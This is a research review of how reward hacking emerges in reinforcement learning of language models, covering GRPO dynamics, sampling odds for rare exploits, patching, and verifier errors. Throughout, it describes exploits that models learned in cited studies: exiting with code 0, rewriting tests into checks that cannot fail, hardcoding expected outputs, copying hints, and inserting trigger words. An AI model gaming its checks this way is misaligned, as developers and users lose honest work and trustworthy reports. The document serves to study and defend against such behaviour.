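The mathematics is not settled. According to *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026), GRPO on average preserves the ratio between two equally rewarded solutions, and variety disappears only through random drift in which solutions the model samples. The disagreement seems to come from different assumptions about how an update changes probabilities. Lochab and colleagues give each solution its own logit, which moves further the more often the model samples that solution. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, a solution's relative growth depends only on its score. Probably neither assumption holds exactly, because a large network shares weights between solutions. But under both, a strategy that starts out rare is at risk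 of disappearing, since drift is also most likely to eliminate strategies the model rarely samples.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, found that models trained on mathematics problems with GRPO and two related methods concentrated on one dominant strategy, and that accuracy eventually dropped abruptly. A KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its original behaviour, did not reliably prevent this.

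Under their definition, two rollouts belong to the same strategy if reinforcing one makes the other more probable and if both respond similarly to updates on other rollouts. Solutions using the same mathematical method mostly reinforced each other, while those using different methods had weak or opposing effects. Researchers could study merging by taking the same measurement across environments, to see whether reinforcing `sys.exit(0)` in one makes a redefined equality method more likely in another. If it does, each exploit helps the model discover the next, which favours consolidation. If the effects oppose each other, the model may learn exploits one at a time, as in Schaul and colleagues' experiments, where progress on one situation held back progress on another.

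Within a single environment, though, self-reinforcement weakens the argument for consolidation, because the general strategy competes with a simpler exploit that the model already uses often and that gets just as much reward.

### What fresh rollouts and patches remove

Training on fresh rollouts also removes an easy narrow solution, because there are no supplied answers to memorize. Remembering an output helps only if the model first produces a successful one and then sees the same prompt again. Repetition can still cause something like overfitting. In the run with up to 50 passes, GRPO reached its best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes. With further training, the model became much less likely than at the start to solve a problem at least once in many attempts.

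An exploit like `sys.exit(0)` works on unfamiliar prompts as long as the verifier has the same flaw. Every prompt from that environment comes with the flaw, so discouraging the exploit requires repairing the verifier rather than adding new problems.

Developers have repaired training environments that models could exploit. In early runs for *Maco-RL* (2026), models looked up fixes in a project's version history or copied the code they were meant to write from leftover build files. The developers removed the history and the leftover files, and protected the test files against changes. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the developers built a "hack agent" to search their environments for exploits, and continued until it could no longer find one that worked.

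A patch can undo much of the crowding out. The undivided policy gradient on the logit of one of several possible behaviours is that behaviour's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose that 95% of rollouts use `sys.exit(0)`, 0.5% use the general strategy and the rest fail. The average reward is 0.955, so the gradient for the general strategy is 0.005 × 0.045, or about 0.0002. If the developers then close the exit-code hole and the general strategy still earns full reward through another hole, the average reward falls to 0.005 and the gradient rises to about 0.005, 22 times as large. The patch removes the narrow solution but not the general one, so it strengthens the argument for consolidation.

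This depends on the model continuing to train after the patch and on the environment having another flaw to exploit. If the developers repair the environment and restart from the original weights, the new run starts without what the old one learned about exploiting. The same rise in the gradient also reinforces honest programming, and reinforces it more than a new exploit if the model solves the problem honestly more often than it finds one. After a thorough repair, only honest programming still earns reward.

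Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested what happens when patching continues throughout training. They built 72 simulated environments around sets of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations whose loopholes authorities or companies later closed. The model proposed strategies, and a second language model simulated their consequences and scored them. After each training iteration, the system wrote a rule against each successful loophole and added it to the prompt. Later strategies that broke the rule got no reward.

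In the 32 historical environments, the trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that real amendments had closed. The same model found 43% when it was given a growing list of patches but its weights stayed fixed. Liu and colleagues also extended training from 10 to 100 iterations in five environments. Scores peaked early, but the model kept finding loopholes until the end.

Many of the later loopholes were earlier ones reworded. The patches often ruled out the visible form of a strategy but not the mechanism behind it, so the model could keep using the mechanism while complying with the patch's wording. Such a patch leaves the narrow solution in place and rewards the model for disguising it.

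The better evidence for a general skill comes from transfer. Models trained only on the historical environments found more loopholes in invented environments than models trained on the invented environments themselves, with the best checkpoint more than 15 percentage points ahead. We would expect this if the model had learned something about finding loopholes in general. But none of the comparison methods trained the weights without patches, so the variety of the historical rules could explain the transfer just as well. Unlike an ordinary set of software tests, the scoring also gave extra reward for beating the best result so far.

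### Replacing what the model learned first

Even if a patch makes the general strategy earn more reward, the network still has to replace features (the internal representations its outputs depend on) that it has already learned. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, propose that grokking and adapting to changed data rely on the same process of replacing features. In grokking, the network replaces the random features that were good enough for memorizing, and after a change in the data, it has to replace those it learned from the old data. Networks are often bad at replacing features learned from old data, a problem known as primacy bias.

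Lyle and colleagues connect the two through the effective learning rate, which measures the size of an update relative to the size of the weights. If a network's output stays the same when all its weights double, an update of a given size changes the output less when the weights are larger. The effective learning rate is the learning rate divided by the weight norm for optimizers like Adam, and by the square of the norm for plain gradient descent. If the weights grow during training, the effective learning rate falls, and the network may be unable to change its features much even though it still receives gradients.

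They tested this on addition modulo 117, training on 20% of the table. They left networks at a learning rate too low for grokking, in some cases for several hundred thousand steps, and then raised it. The networks grokked soon after an increase to 0.01, but not after an increase to only 0.001. Networks held at a constant weight norm also generalized quickly, so the norm doesn't have to shrink. This suggests that smaller weights may have helped in *Omnigrok* partly because each update changes them by a larger proportion. Changing the features isn't always enough, though. In a version of the network with additional normalization layers, holding the norm constant prevented generalization until the researchers also applied weight decay to the scale of those layers.

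The same method worked when the data changed. Image classifiers that start with a small part of a dataset usually end up worse than those trained on all of it from the beginning. Raising the learning rate again when the rest of the data arrived closed that gap, provided the weight norm stayed under control. In reinforcement learning on Atari games, the results varied from game to game, and high learning rates made some runs unstable. Raising the rate repeatedly early on and then keeping it low for a long period improved results more consistently when the agents made many updates relative to new experience.

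So a model can still switch to a general solution late in training, even if its data changes. This depends partly on how strongly its updates can still alter its features. If its effective updates are small or shrinking, the model might keep the features behind its first exploits and adjust them after each patch, which would weaken the argument for consolidation. However, the Atari agents learned to estimate the value of actions from stored experience, so they are only a rough guide to a language model that trains on its latest rollouts.

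### Delayed generalization without repeated examples

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* found delayed generalization without repeated data. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that this earlier work fine-tuned the models before testing them and defined grokking by training loss alone. Muckatira and colleagues instead looked for the effect in pretraining itself.

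The researchers trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps and tested their grammar on pairs of sentences such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. For each pair, the researchers identified the short phrase containing the contrast, here "Paula references" or "Paula reference". They counted the pair as exposed if either version of the phrase appeared word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise. They compared how long the model took to reach 80% accuracy on each group.

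On five types of grammatical contrast, the models usually learned the exposed pairs first, and in the main model the other pairs lagged by 100 to 900 steps. Random splits of the pairs into groups of the same sizes rarely produced lags as long. The models therefore did better on familiar phrases before they extended the pattern to unfamiliar ones, even though training did not make repeated passes through a fixed dataset.

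The main analysis covers only five of the test set's 67 types of contrast. Six met the researchers' requirements, which included a measurable rise in accuracy during the 2,000 steps, but the researchers dropped one because it showed no lag. We therefore can't tell from the study how common the effect is. An unexposed phrase may also follow a rule that appears in thousands of other training sentences. The phrases that appear in web text probably contain more common words, which could make those pairs easier for reasons unrelated to exposure, and the random groups don't rule this out.

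Still, the objection is partly right, since a lag between familiar and unfamiliar cases doesn't require many passes over the same examples. But a rare exploiting strategy appears in training only as often as the model produces it, whereas the frequency of a rare verb form in pretraining text depends on how often people write it, not on the probability the model gives it. Each occurrence of the verb form also produces a gradient close to the full supervised strength of 1 − p.

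## Sparse rewards and exploration

In on-policy reinforcement learning, a model must sample a strategy before training can reinforce it, a requirement that supervised grokking lacks. If a general strategy for exploiting the flawed reward never appears in the rollouts, training can make it more likely only indirectly, by reinforcing something related to it.

### The odds of sampling a strategy

How long a rare strategy takes to appear depends on its probability and the number of rollouts per step. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used 48 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, or 768 rollouts per step. At that rate, a strategy with a one-in-a-million probability per rollout would appear about once every 1,300 steps, which would take about four days on their 16 GPUs.

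| Probability per rollout | Average wait | Chance of appearing within 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 steps | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13 steps | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 130 steps | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 1,302 steps | 54% |
| 1 in 10 million | 13,021 steps | 7% |

One appearance of the strategy may not be enough, because even if the next update doubled the strategy's probability, the next appearance would be about 650 steps away on average.

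Small experiments can therefore miss strategies that a large training run would find. DeepSeek's R1-Zero produced more than five million rollouts, enough for a strategy with a one-in-a-million chance per rollout to appear about five times. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) studied reward hacking in runs of 200 steps with 256 rollouts per step, and a run of that size has a 5% chance of including such a strategy at least once.

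Planted exploits spread faster when they start out more common. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect rewarded a small language model for using a particular word in stories about an ancient forest, without telling it about the reward. "Midnight", which was in 1.6% of stories at the start, reached half of them after 18 steps. "Copper", which started at 0.3%, took 45 steps. "Tuesday", which started at 0.16%, had reached 48% when the run ended at step 100. The company concludes that rare exploits are slow to emerge but that no exploit is too rare. The second claim goes beyond the evidence, because even "Tuesday" started in about one story in 600 and, with a batch of 128, would turn up about every five steps from the beginning.

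The initial exploit rate doesn't by itself determine how soon exploits become common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems with exploitable tests and recorded when exploits first made up half of the rollouts. Sampling more rollouts per prompt could make this happen earlier, as expected, since more samples give more chances to find an exploit. But some models that exploited more often at the start took longer to reach that point, and the timing varied a lot between repeated runs of the same recipe.

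### A plateau with almost no reward

Sun and colleagues use the word "grokking" for what happened when their model found a rare solution. Their puzzles come from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model has to write the factory as a program in a language the researchers invented, so the model cannot have seen solutions during pretraining. In the main set of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot if a given sequence, such as blue-red-red-red, appears anywhere on its tape. There are 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing.

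The 4-billion-parameter model solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts. One of its failed programs rejected every robot whose tape did not begin with the sequence. A correct program must track how much of the sequence it has just read and return to the right point after a mismatch.

A model that fails 128 times may still be able to succeed. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) distinguishes the solutions a model could produce in principle from those it produces often enough to show up within a fixed number of attempts. For a single puzzle, 128 failures rule out only success rates above about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. A rate of 2.3% across the training set would give 18 successes per step. The model also failed the harder test of direct training. With the usual all-or-nothing reward, it made no progress because its groups contained no successes.

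Sun and colleagues got around this by first rewarding the model for the fraction of tests its program passed. Progress on this reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. They then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, and then the rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

This looks like grokking on a graph, but the model was in a different state during the plateau. It was failing on its training puzzles, whereas the network in the division experiment already got nearly every training question right and failed on new ones. The puzzle model had no memorized solutions for a general one to replace, and it received almost no reward, since 1% of 768 rollouts is fewer than eight successes per step. The 450 steps were a search for working programs. Once successes were common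 enough, each update produced more of them, which is how an initially rare behaviour rises sharply under a policy gradient.

The attempts to shorten the plateau fit this explanation, since both supplied information about success that a search lacks. When Sun and colleagues saved successful rollouts and added up to three of them back whenever the same puzzle returned, the jump came earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. Showing the model which tests it had failed and letting it continue from there also made the jump come earlier, but training became less stable.

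The plateau is even harder to explain by memorization in a second task, where the model trained on 6,000 problems that required writing programs to simulate bouncing balls. Reward stayed near zero until about step 200, then jumped to around 70%. By then the model had seen each problem less than twice on average.

More training did not always help. In another set of puzzles, the factory has to add colours to the front of the tape, which is hard because the game only lets players add them at the back. Here the warm-up raised partial credit slightly, but the model never wrote a program that passed every test. Further training can lead a grokking network to a general solution if it was stopped too early, but it does not help a model that never samples a success, because that model has no successes to learn from.

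### Easier tasks as stepping stones

A plateau can persist even when the model sometimes earns a reward by chance. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified transformer that can already perform single steps of a calculation and has to learn to chain them. It gets a reward only if the final result is right. On long chains, the model at first reaches the right result by accident, usually through wrong intermediate steps, so reinforcing these successes teaches it almost nothing.

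If the training set also contains shorter chains, the model masters those first, and practising them keeps improving features that longer chains need. When each length is only a few times the previous one, the model progresses smoothly from one to the next. When the gaps are much larger, reward on the next length stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in multiplication experiments that varied the number of digits. They also proved that supervised training avoids this long delay because it corrects every intermediate step.

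Hidden progress can therefore precede a sudden rise in performance in reinforcement learning, as it can in supervised grokking. In this theory, the progress comes from easier tasks that share features with the hard one, so it depends on which other tasks are in the training set.

This would let simple exploits prepare a model for a general exploiting strategy if they involve some of the same skills. Sun and colleagues show how much that condition matters. They replaced the partial-credit warm-up with easier puzzles and tried two versions of the middle stage. The model almost completely mastered the main set when the middle stage used puzzles about matching patterns, but not when it used similarly difficult puzzles about comparing binary numbers.

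By the same reasoning, learning to write `sys.exit(0)` may do little to prepare a model for analysing an unfamiliar verifier. Learning to store expected outputs might help more, since the model has to find out what the tests check. Unlike `sys.exit(0)`, which either works or doesn't, storing outputs can also partly succeed if the verifier gives partial credit, because a program that stores one output passes one test.

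### Learning an exploit from a few examples

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked whether models find exploits through reinforcement learning alone or need to have seen them before. The model gets several numbers and has to combine them with arithmetic to reach a target. It returns two files, one with the problem and its answer and one with the test. The reward depends on whether the returned test passes, so the model can cheat by changing the numbers, the target or the test. The researchers also checked each answer against the original problem, but did not use the result in the reward.

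Of eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned the exploit through reinforcement learning alone. The other six got better at the arithmetic, even though the exploit was available throughout training.

The researchers then added a common preliminary stage, fine-tuning the models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept every solution that passed its returned test, including fewer than 200 exploits (about 1.2%) that o4-mini had written without being prompted to cheat.

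After this stage, the models' exploit rates were still close to zero. But within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the rates had risen sharply in most of the larger models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not learned to exploit before, reached 80 to 90% during training. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, stayed below 20%.

A control run links the change to the exploiting examples. When Khalifa and colleagues removed them and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, exploits stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of problems legitimately. They also fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5, 10 or 20% were exploits. Exploiting increased more slowly at 5% than at the higher percentages, and in two of the models it also plateaued at a lower level.

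The sampling odds may explain why so few examples can matter. These runs had 256 rollouts per step, so a model that exploits in one rollout out of 1,000 would do so about once every four steps. A test with a few hundred rollouts could easily miss exploits this rare, but 100 training steps would produce about 25 of them for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

The examples also influenced which exploit the model learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen them, overrode the test in nearly all of its exploits. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which found its exploit through reinforcement learning alone, left the test unchanged and changed the target to a number it could reach.

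### How far the exploits transferred

Khalifa and colleagues then tested three of the models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems not used in training. They showed each model up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. They counted how many of the solutions that passed the visible tests did so by exploiting them.

| Model | Before any training | After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
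|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |

The third model, Qwen3-8B, was still at 3% after fine-tuning and rose to 17% after reinforcement learning. On harder problems from the website LeetCode, the three models ended at 10 to 14%.

In the arithmetic game, the models had mostly learned to override the test. On HumanEval, they wrote the expected outputs into their programs. One program returned 6 for the first visible input, 14 for the second and 0 for everything else. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models carried over a disposition to exploit the reward rather than a specific technique.

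This is some of the more direct evidence that learning one exploit makes others more likely, but it doesn't show that the models learned a general strategy for exploiting verifiers. The untrained models already hardcoded visible outputs occasionally, so training may have made this more common without teaching the models to analyse a new verifier. The HumanEval prompt also closely resembled the training prompt, including the two files and the instruction to make the test pass. The language model that identified exploits used criteria that described hardcoding, so it was best suited to finding that kind of exploit.

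*SimHack* provides weaker evidence that exploits spread in the same way between problems within one environment. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to the outcomes of real runs and used it to estimate how much reinforcing exploits on one problem raised their probability on others. The effect was strong for some problems, so a lucky success on one of those can make exploits more likely on problems where the model has not yet found any.

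### Failed exploits, honest work, successful exploits

A model can try an exploit often and still rarely get it to work. Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The models could rewrite the function that tested their programs, though the prompt never suggested doing so. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all the tests.

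Training went through three phases. For about the first 10 steps, the models rewrote the test function in many rollouts, but the new tests contained real checks that the models' programs failed. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. After that, they went back to rewriting the tests, but replaced the checks with print statements that could not fail. By the end, Phi exploited the test function on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 79%. Both models followed this pattern with all five random seeds.

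Wu and Tang treat the first phase as failed hacking. Some of it may have been less deliberate, because programmers routinely test their own code, and an honest programmer would write a test with real checks. In either case, the models often rewrote the test function from the first step but rarely in the way that earned reward. They had to find the detail that made the exploit work by exploration.

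Wu and Tang suggest that the middle phase refined the models' understanding of what passes, which helped them exploit more effectively later, but they didn't test this directly. Reinforcement learning may instead have first discouraged the failing rewrites and then amplified the first few successful ones, which would require no new understanding.

The researchers tested whether models return to exploits because they earn too little reward from honest solutions. With easier problems, Phi continued to solve them honestly and never returned to rewriting tests, while Llama, which solved fewer, still returned to it. The researchers also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10. Successful exploits took over sooner when the limit was lower.

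Prime Intellect's experiments had a similar result. When the model had almost no chance of satisfying the stated instructions, the hidden keyword appeared in half of the rollouts after 38 steps. When it could improve gradually on the instructions, this took 58 or 77 steps. Sparse rewards for the intended task thus make a model learn the exploit faster, whereas sparse rewards for the exploit slow this down. If a model can't do the task, a rare exploit competes with fewer other rewarded responses when it appears.

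Successful exploits rise late and sharply. However, the models replaced a failing version of an exploit with a working one within a single environment, so the three phases do not show exploits merging.

### What models already try

The argument for consolidation is weaker if a general strategy for exploiting the reward is so rare that a run never samples it. If the strategy appeared in one in 10 million samples, it probably would not come up in 1,000 steps of the size that Sun and colleagues used. At one in 10,000, it would come up about once every 13 steps, and exploration would hardly be an obstacle. The argument therefore depends a lot on how often the model uses the strategy after earlier training.

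The rate can be high for individual exploits. The 1.2% in o4-mini's filtered solutions would amount to about nine exploits in a step of 768 rollouts. But the rate varies a lot between models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that Qwen models learned to exploit coding problems very slowly under reinforcement learning unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. After supervised fine-tuning on exploits, GPT-OSS models extended the behaviour to other coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

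Individual exploits also don't have to come from a general strategy. In *reward hacking indicators*, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on exploits and measured how often it used exploits of other types. At the first checkpoint, the model used two such exploits in about 10,000 attempts, even though the problems contained hints about the flaw. A search of its written reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass" found none for 35 of 56 successful exploits at an early checkpoint, and none for only 32 of 192 at a later one.

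The early exploits therefore looked accidental, while the later ones looked deliberate. The experiment used supervised training on known exploits, so reinforcement learning may proceed differently. But if its first successes are also accidental, they will reinforce the code that happened to work and do little to reinforce studying the verifier. That would favour narrow exploits early in training.

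Long tasks give a model more chances to search within one rollout. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five current models played sequences of ten *Wordle* games, with a memory of earlier games and a hidden way to find the solution. Three of them discovered the exploit in at least some sequences, often only after several games, and almost always used it again afterwards. The models were not trained between games. If the same thing happens during reinforcement learning, a model that finds and uses a flaw within one rollout can earn reward for the whole procedure, including the search.

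A general strategy also has more opportunities to appear than a narrow exploit. Suppose training spreads 768 rollouts per step evenly over 100 environments. An exploit that works in only one environment, and appears in one in 1,000 rollouts there, turns up about once in 130 steps. A general strategy that is ten times rarer per rollout, but can appear in every environment, turns up about once in 13 steps. If reinforcing it in one environment also makes it more likely in the others, a single success can lead to rewards in many environments. Whether it then displaces the narrow exploits depends on how quickly it earns reward compared with them.

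The rate that pretraining supplies may fall during training, though. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) finds that training tends to eliminate rare words and symbols that open up new lines of reasoning, and that protecting them lets exploration continue for about 3,000 steps. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar loss between stages of training. Models first trained to follow instructions became less likely to sample correct solutions to mathematics problems, which limited what they learned from later training on mathematics. A general exploiting strategy that a model can sample at the start of a run could become too rare to find after thousands of steps on other tasks. In that case, the order of the environments would matter as well as their number, and training for longer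 could make consolidation less likely.

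## Random and systematic errors in the reward

The second condition for grokking is that a narrow solution fits the training signal completely. In reinforcement learning, that signal is the verifier's verdict, which is sometimes wrong. What a model learns from wrong verdicts depends on whether the errors follow a pattern.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, as when a verifier reverses each verdict with 10% probability. It is systematic if its probability depends on something else about the prompt or the output, as when a verifier accepts every program that finishes with exit code 0. A model can learn to trigger systematic errors, but it can change how often random errors occur only by being right or wrong more often.

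### Wrong labels in supervised grokking

Grokking can still occur when many of the training answers are wrong at random. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained small networks on modular addition after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. Without weight decay, a network memorized the wrong answers and still got nearly all new sums right. With weight decay, it gave the true sums even for the examples with wrong answers, so its training accuracy was only about 65% while its test accuracy was near 100%.

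In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) made 80% of the training answers wrong, and their networks appeared to fail on new sums. But when they kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. The networks had learned the rule, but the memorized errors were masking it.

The network can still learn the correct rule because the random errors don't follow a second rule that it could learn instead. In addition modulo 113, each sum has 112 possible wrong answers. If 80% of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, the right answer has a 20% chance of being the label, while each wrong answer has a chance of about 0.7%.

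A model can memorize a wrong label in a fixed dataset because the label is the same on every pass. A verifier with random errors usually errs independently on each rollout, so the model has no consistent error to memorize.

### How random errors affect learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived what random errors do to a model trained with GRPO. Suppose that the model's output is wrong with probability p. The verifier accepts correct outputs at the true positive rate, TPR, and wrong ones at the false positive rate, FPR. The average reward is

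$$q = \text{TPR}\,(1-p) + \text{FPR}\,p = \text{TPR} - Jp, \qquad J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

J is Youden's index, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong outputs at a higher rate than right ones.

The standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(q(1 − q)). Under GRPO, a correct output has an average advantage of (TPR − q)/σ = Jp/σ, and a wrong one has (FPR − q)/σ = −J(1 − p)/σ. The gap between them is J/σ.

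If a single logit controls p, the update lowers that logit by p(1 − p) times the gap, and p falls by another factor of p(1 − p) times the change in the logit. With step size η, the share of wrong outputs changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,[p(1-p)]^2$$

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines how the share of wrong outputs changes. When J is positive, the share shrinks toward zero. When J is zero, it stays the same on average, and when J is negative, it grows until nearly every output is wrong. As long as J is positive, random errors affect how fast the model learns but not the final result. Rad and colleagues estimate that a verifier with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one.

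A KL penalty changes this conclusion, because training then settles where the penalty balances the reward. A noisier verifier shrinks the average difference in reward between correct and wrong outputs, so a larger share of outputs remains wrong even after unlimited training.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with 8 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. They randomly reversed the results of the software tests at set rates and trained for 1,410 steps, or two passes through the problems. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

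| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear, but the runs were too short to show whether training with the noisy verifiers would eventually have matched training with the perfect one.

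The two runs with J = 0.3 differ because σ differs. Most programs were wrong at the start, so accepting 70% of the wrong ones in the false-positive run made rewards common and raised σ, which GRPO divides by. With the starting accuracy of 12.8%, the equation predicts an initial learning speed of 52% of the noise-free speed when all the errors are false negatives, and 23% when they are all false positives. The observed gains were 40% and 23% of the noise-free gain, respectively. The comparison is rough because the calculation treats every problem as equally hard, but it suggests that false positives can impair learning more than false negatives even when the model cannot exploit them.

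Other experiments fit the theory less well. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after training without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although J was still 0.4.

Purely random rewards have improved some models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test when trained with random rewards, and 29.1 points with accurate ones. Researchers disagree about why random rewards helped. The model may have seen the test questions in pretraining, or GRPO's limit on update size may favour behaviours the model already produces often. If the second explanation is right, random rewards could also strengthen an exploit that the model already uses often.

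### How a good average hides an exploit

The equation for p assumes that the verifier accepts every kind of wrong output equally often. Under that assumption, Rad and colleagues predict that the wrong outputs become more evenly distributed as they die out, so none comes to dominate the others. An exploit violates the assumption because the verifier accepts it much more often than other wrong outputs.

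Suppose a model solves 60% of its programming problems when it tries. The verifier accepts 95% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, so J is 0.75. An honest attempt then earns the reward with probability

$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.20 = 0.57 + 0.08 = 0.65$$

An exploit that always passes the verifier has a higher average advantage than a correct program, because the verifier rejects one correct program in twenty. While the exploit is still rare, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.48, and the average advantage is +0.73 for the exploit, +0.63 for a correct program and −0.94 for a wrong one.

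An auditor would get almost no warning of this from J, because J is an average over everything the model currently writes. The table shows what the auditor would measure as the exploit spreads, if the model's honest attempts stayed the same.

| Rollouts that use the exploit | Wrong outputs accepted | J |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20.2% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 37% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 77% | 0.18 |
| 90% | 97% | −0.02 |

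J reaches zero only when about 86% of rollouts use the exploit. By then the model has mostly stopped programming.

The exploit's lead shrinks as the model gets better at solving the problems. If the model learned to solve every problem, honest attempts would earn the reward 95% of the time, and the lead would fall from 35 percentage points to 5. This fits Wu and Tang's finding that exploits took over when the problems were too hard for the model to earn much reward honestly.

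*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) reports a collapse of this kind in a small language model. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last two digits, so copying the hint always passed. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on examples that were 30% correct, 30% accepted but wrong, and 40% rejected. If the model reproduced that mixture, the verifier would accept every correct output and 43% of the wrong ones, so J would start at 0.57. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

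Correct outputs and copied hints earned the same reward here, so the difference must come from how updates to one affect the other. Moya and colleagues worked out when the exploit gains on correct outputs. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which the weights must move to make correct, accepted-but-wrong and rejected outputs more probable, and let h be the wrong share of accepted outputs. In their idealized model of training, which uses exact gradients and a verifier that never rejects a correct output, h grows if

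$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + h\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The second term is never negative and increases with h, so it reinforces an exploit more strongly when the exploit is already common. The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones favour the exploit even more, but it can also be negative and hold the exploit back. In a simpler simulated task, correctness rose throughout when the exploit initially made up 10% of accepted outputs, rose and then fell when it made up 30%, and fell throughout when it made up 50%.

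Moya and colleagues also proved that the rewards and outputs logged in training cannot, in general, reveal an exploit without independent information about correctness, because the log would be the same if the accepted outputs were all correct. When they checked a quarter of the accepted outputs against the true answers and used the results to adjust each update, 95.2% of the outputs on test prompts were correct.

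### "Certainly" and "python"

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors on the same task, adding and subtracting decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models with a variant of GRPO for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four attempts at each. They varied only the verifier's errors. The table gives accuracy on new questions after training.

| Verifier error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
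|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting symbol | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

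Random errors mostly slowed learning. The systematic false negative did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid the symbol. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that caused the program identifying the language to make errors.

The systematic false positives were much more damaging. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, it was passing nearly all wrong answers by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned the full reward, and the models stopped improving.

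The two trigger words had different effects because the models learned a way of answering along with each word. After "Certainly", they usually did the arithmetic properly, so accuracy levelled off at a moderate value. To use the word "python", they wrote Python code they could not run and then made up its result.

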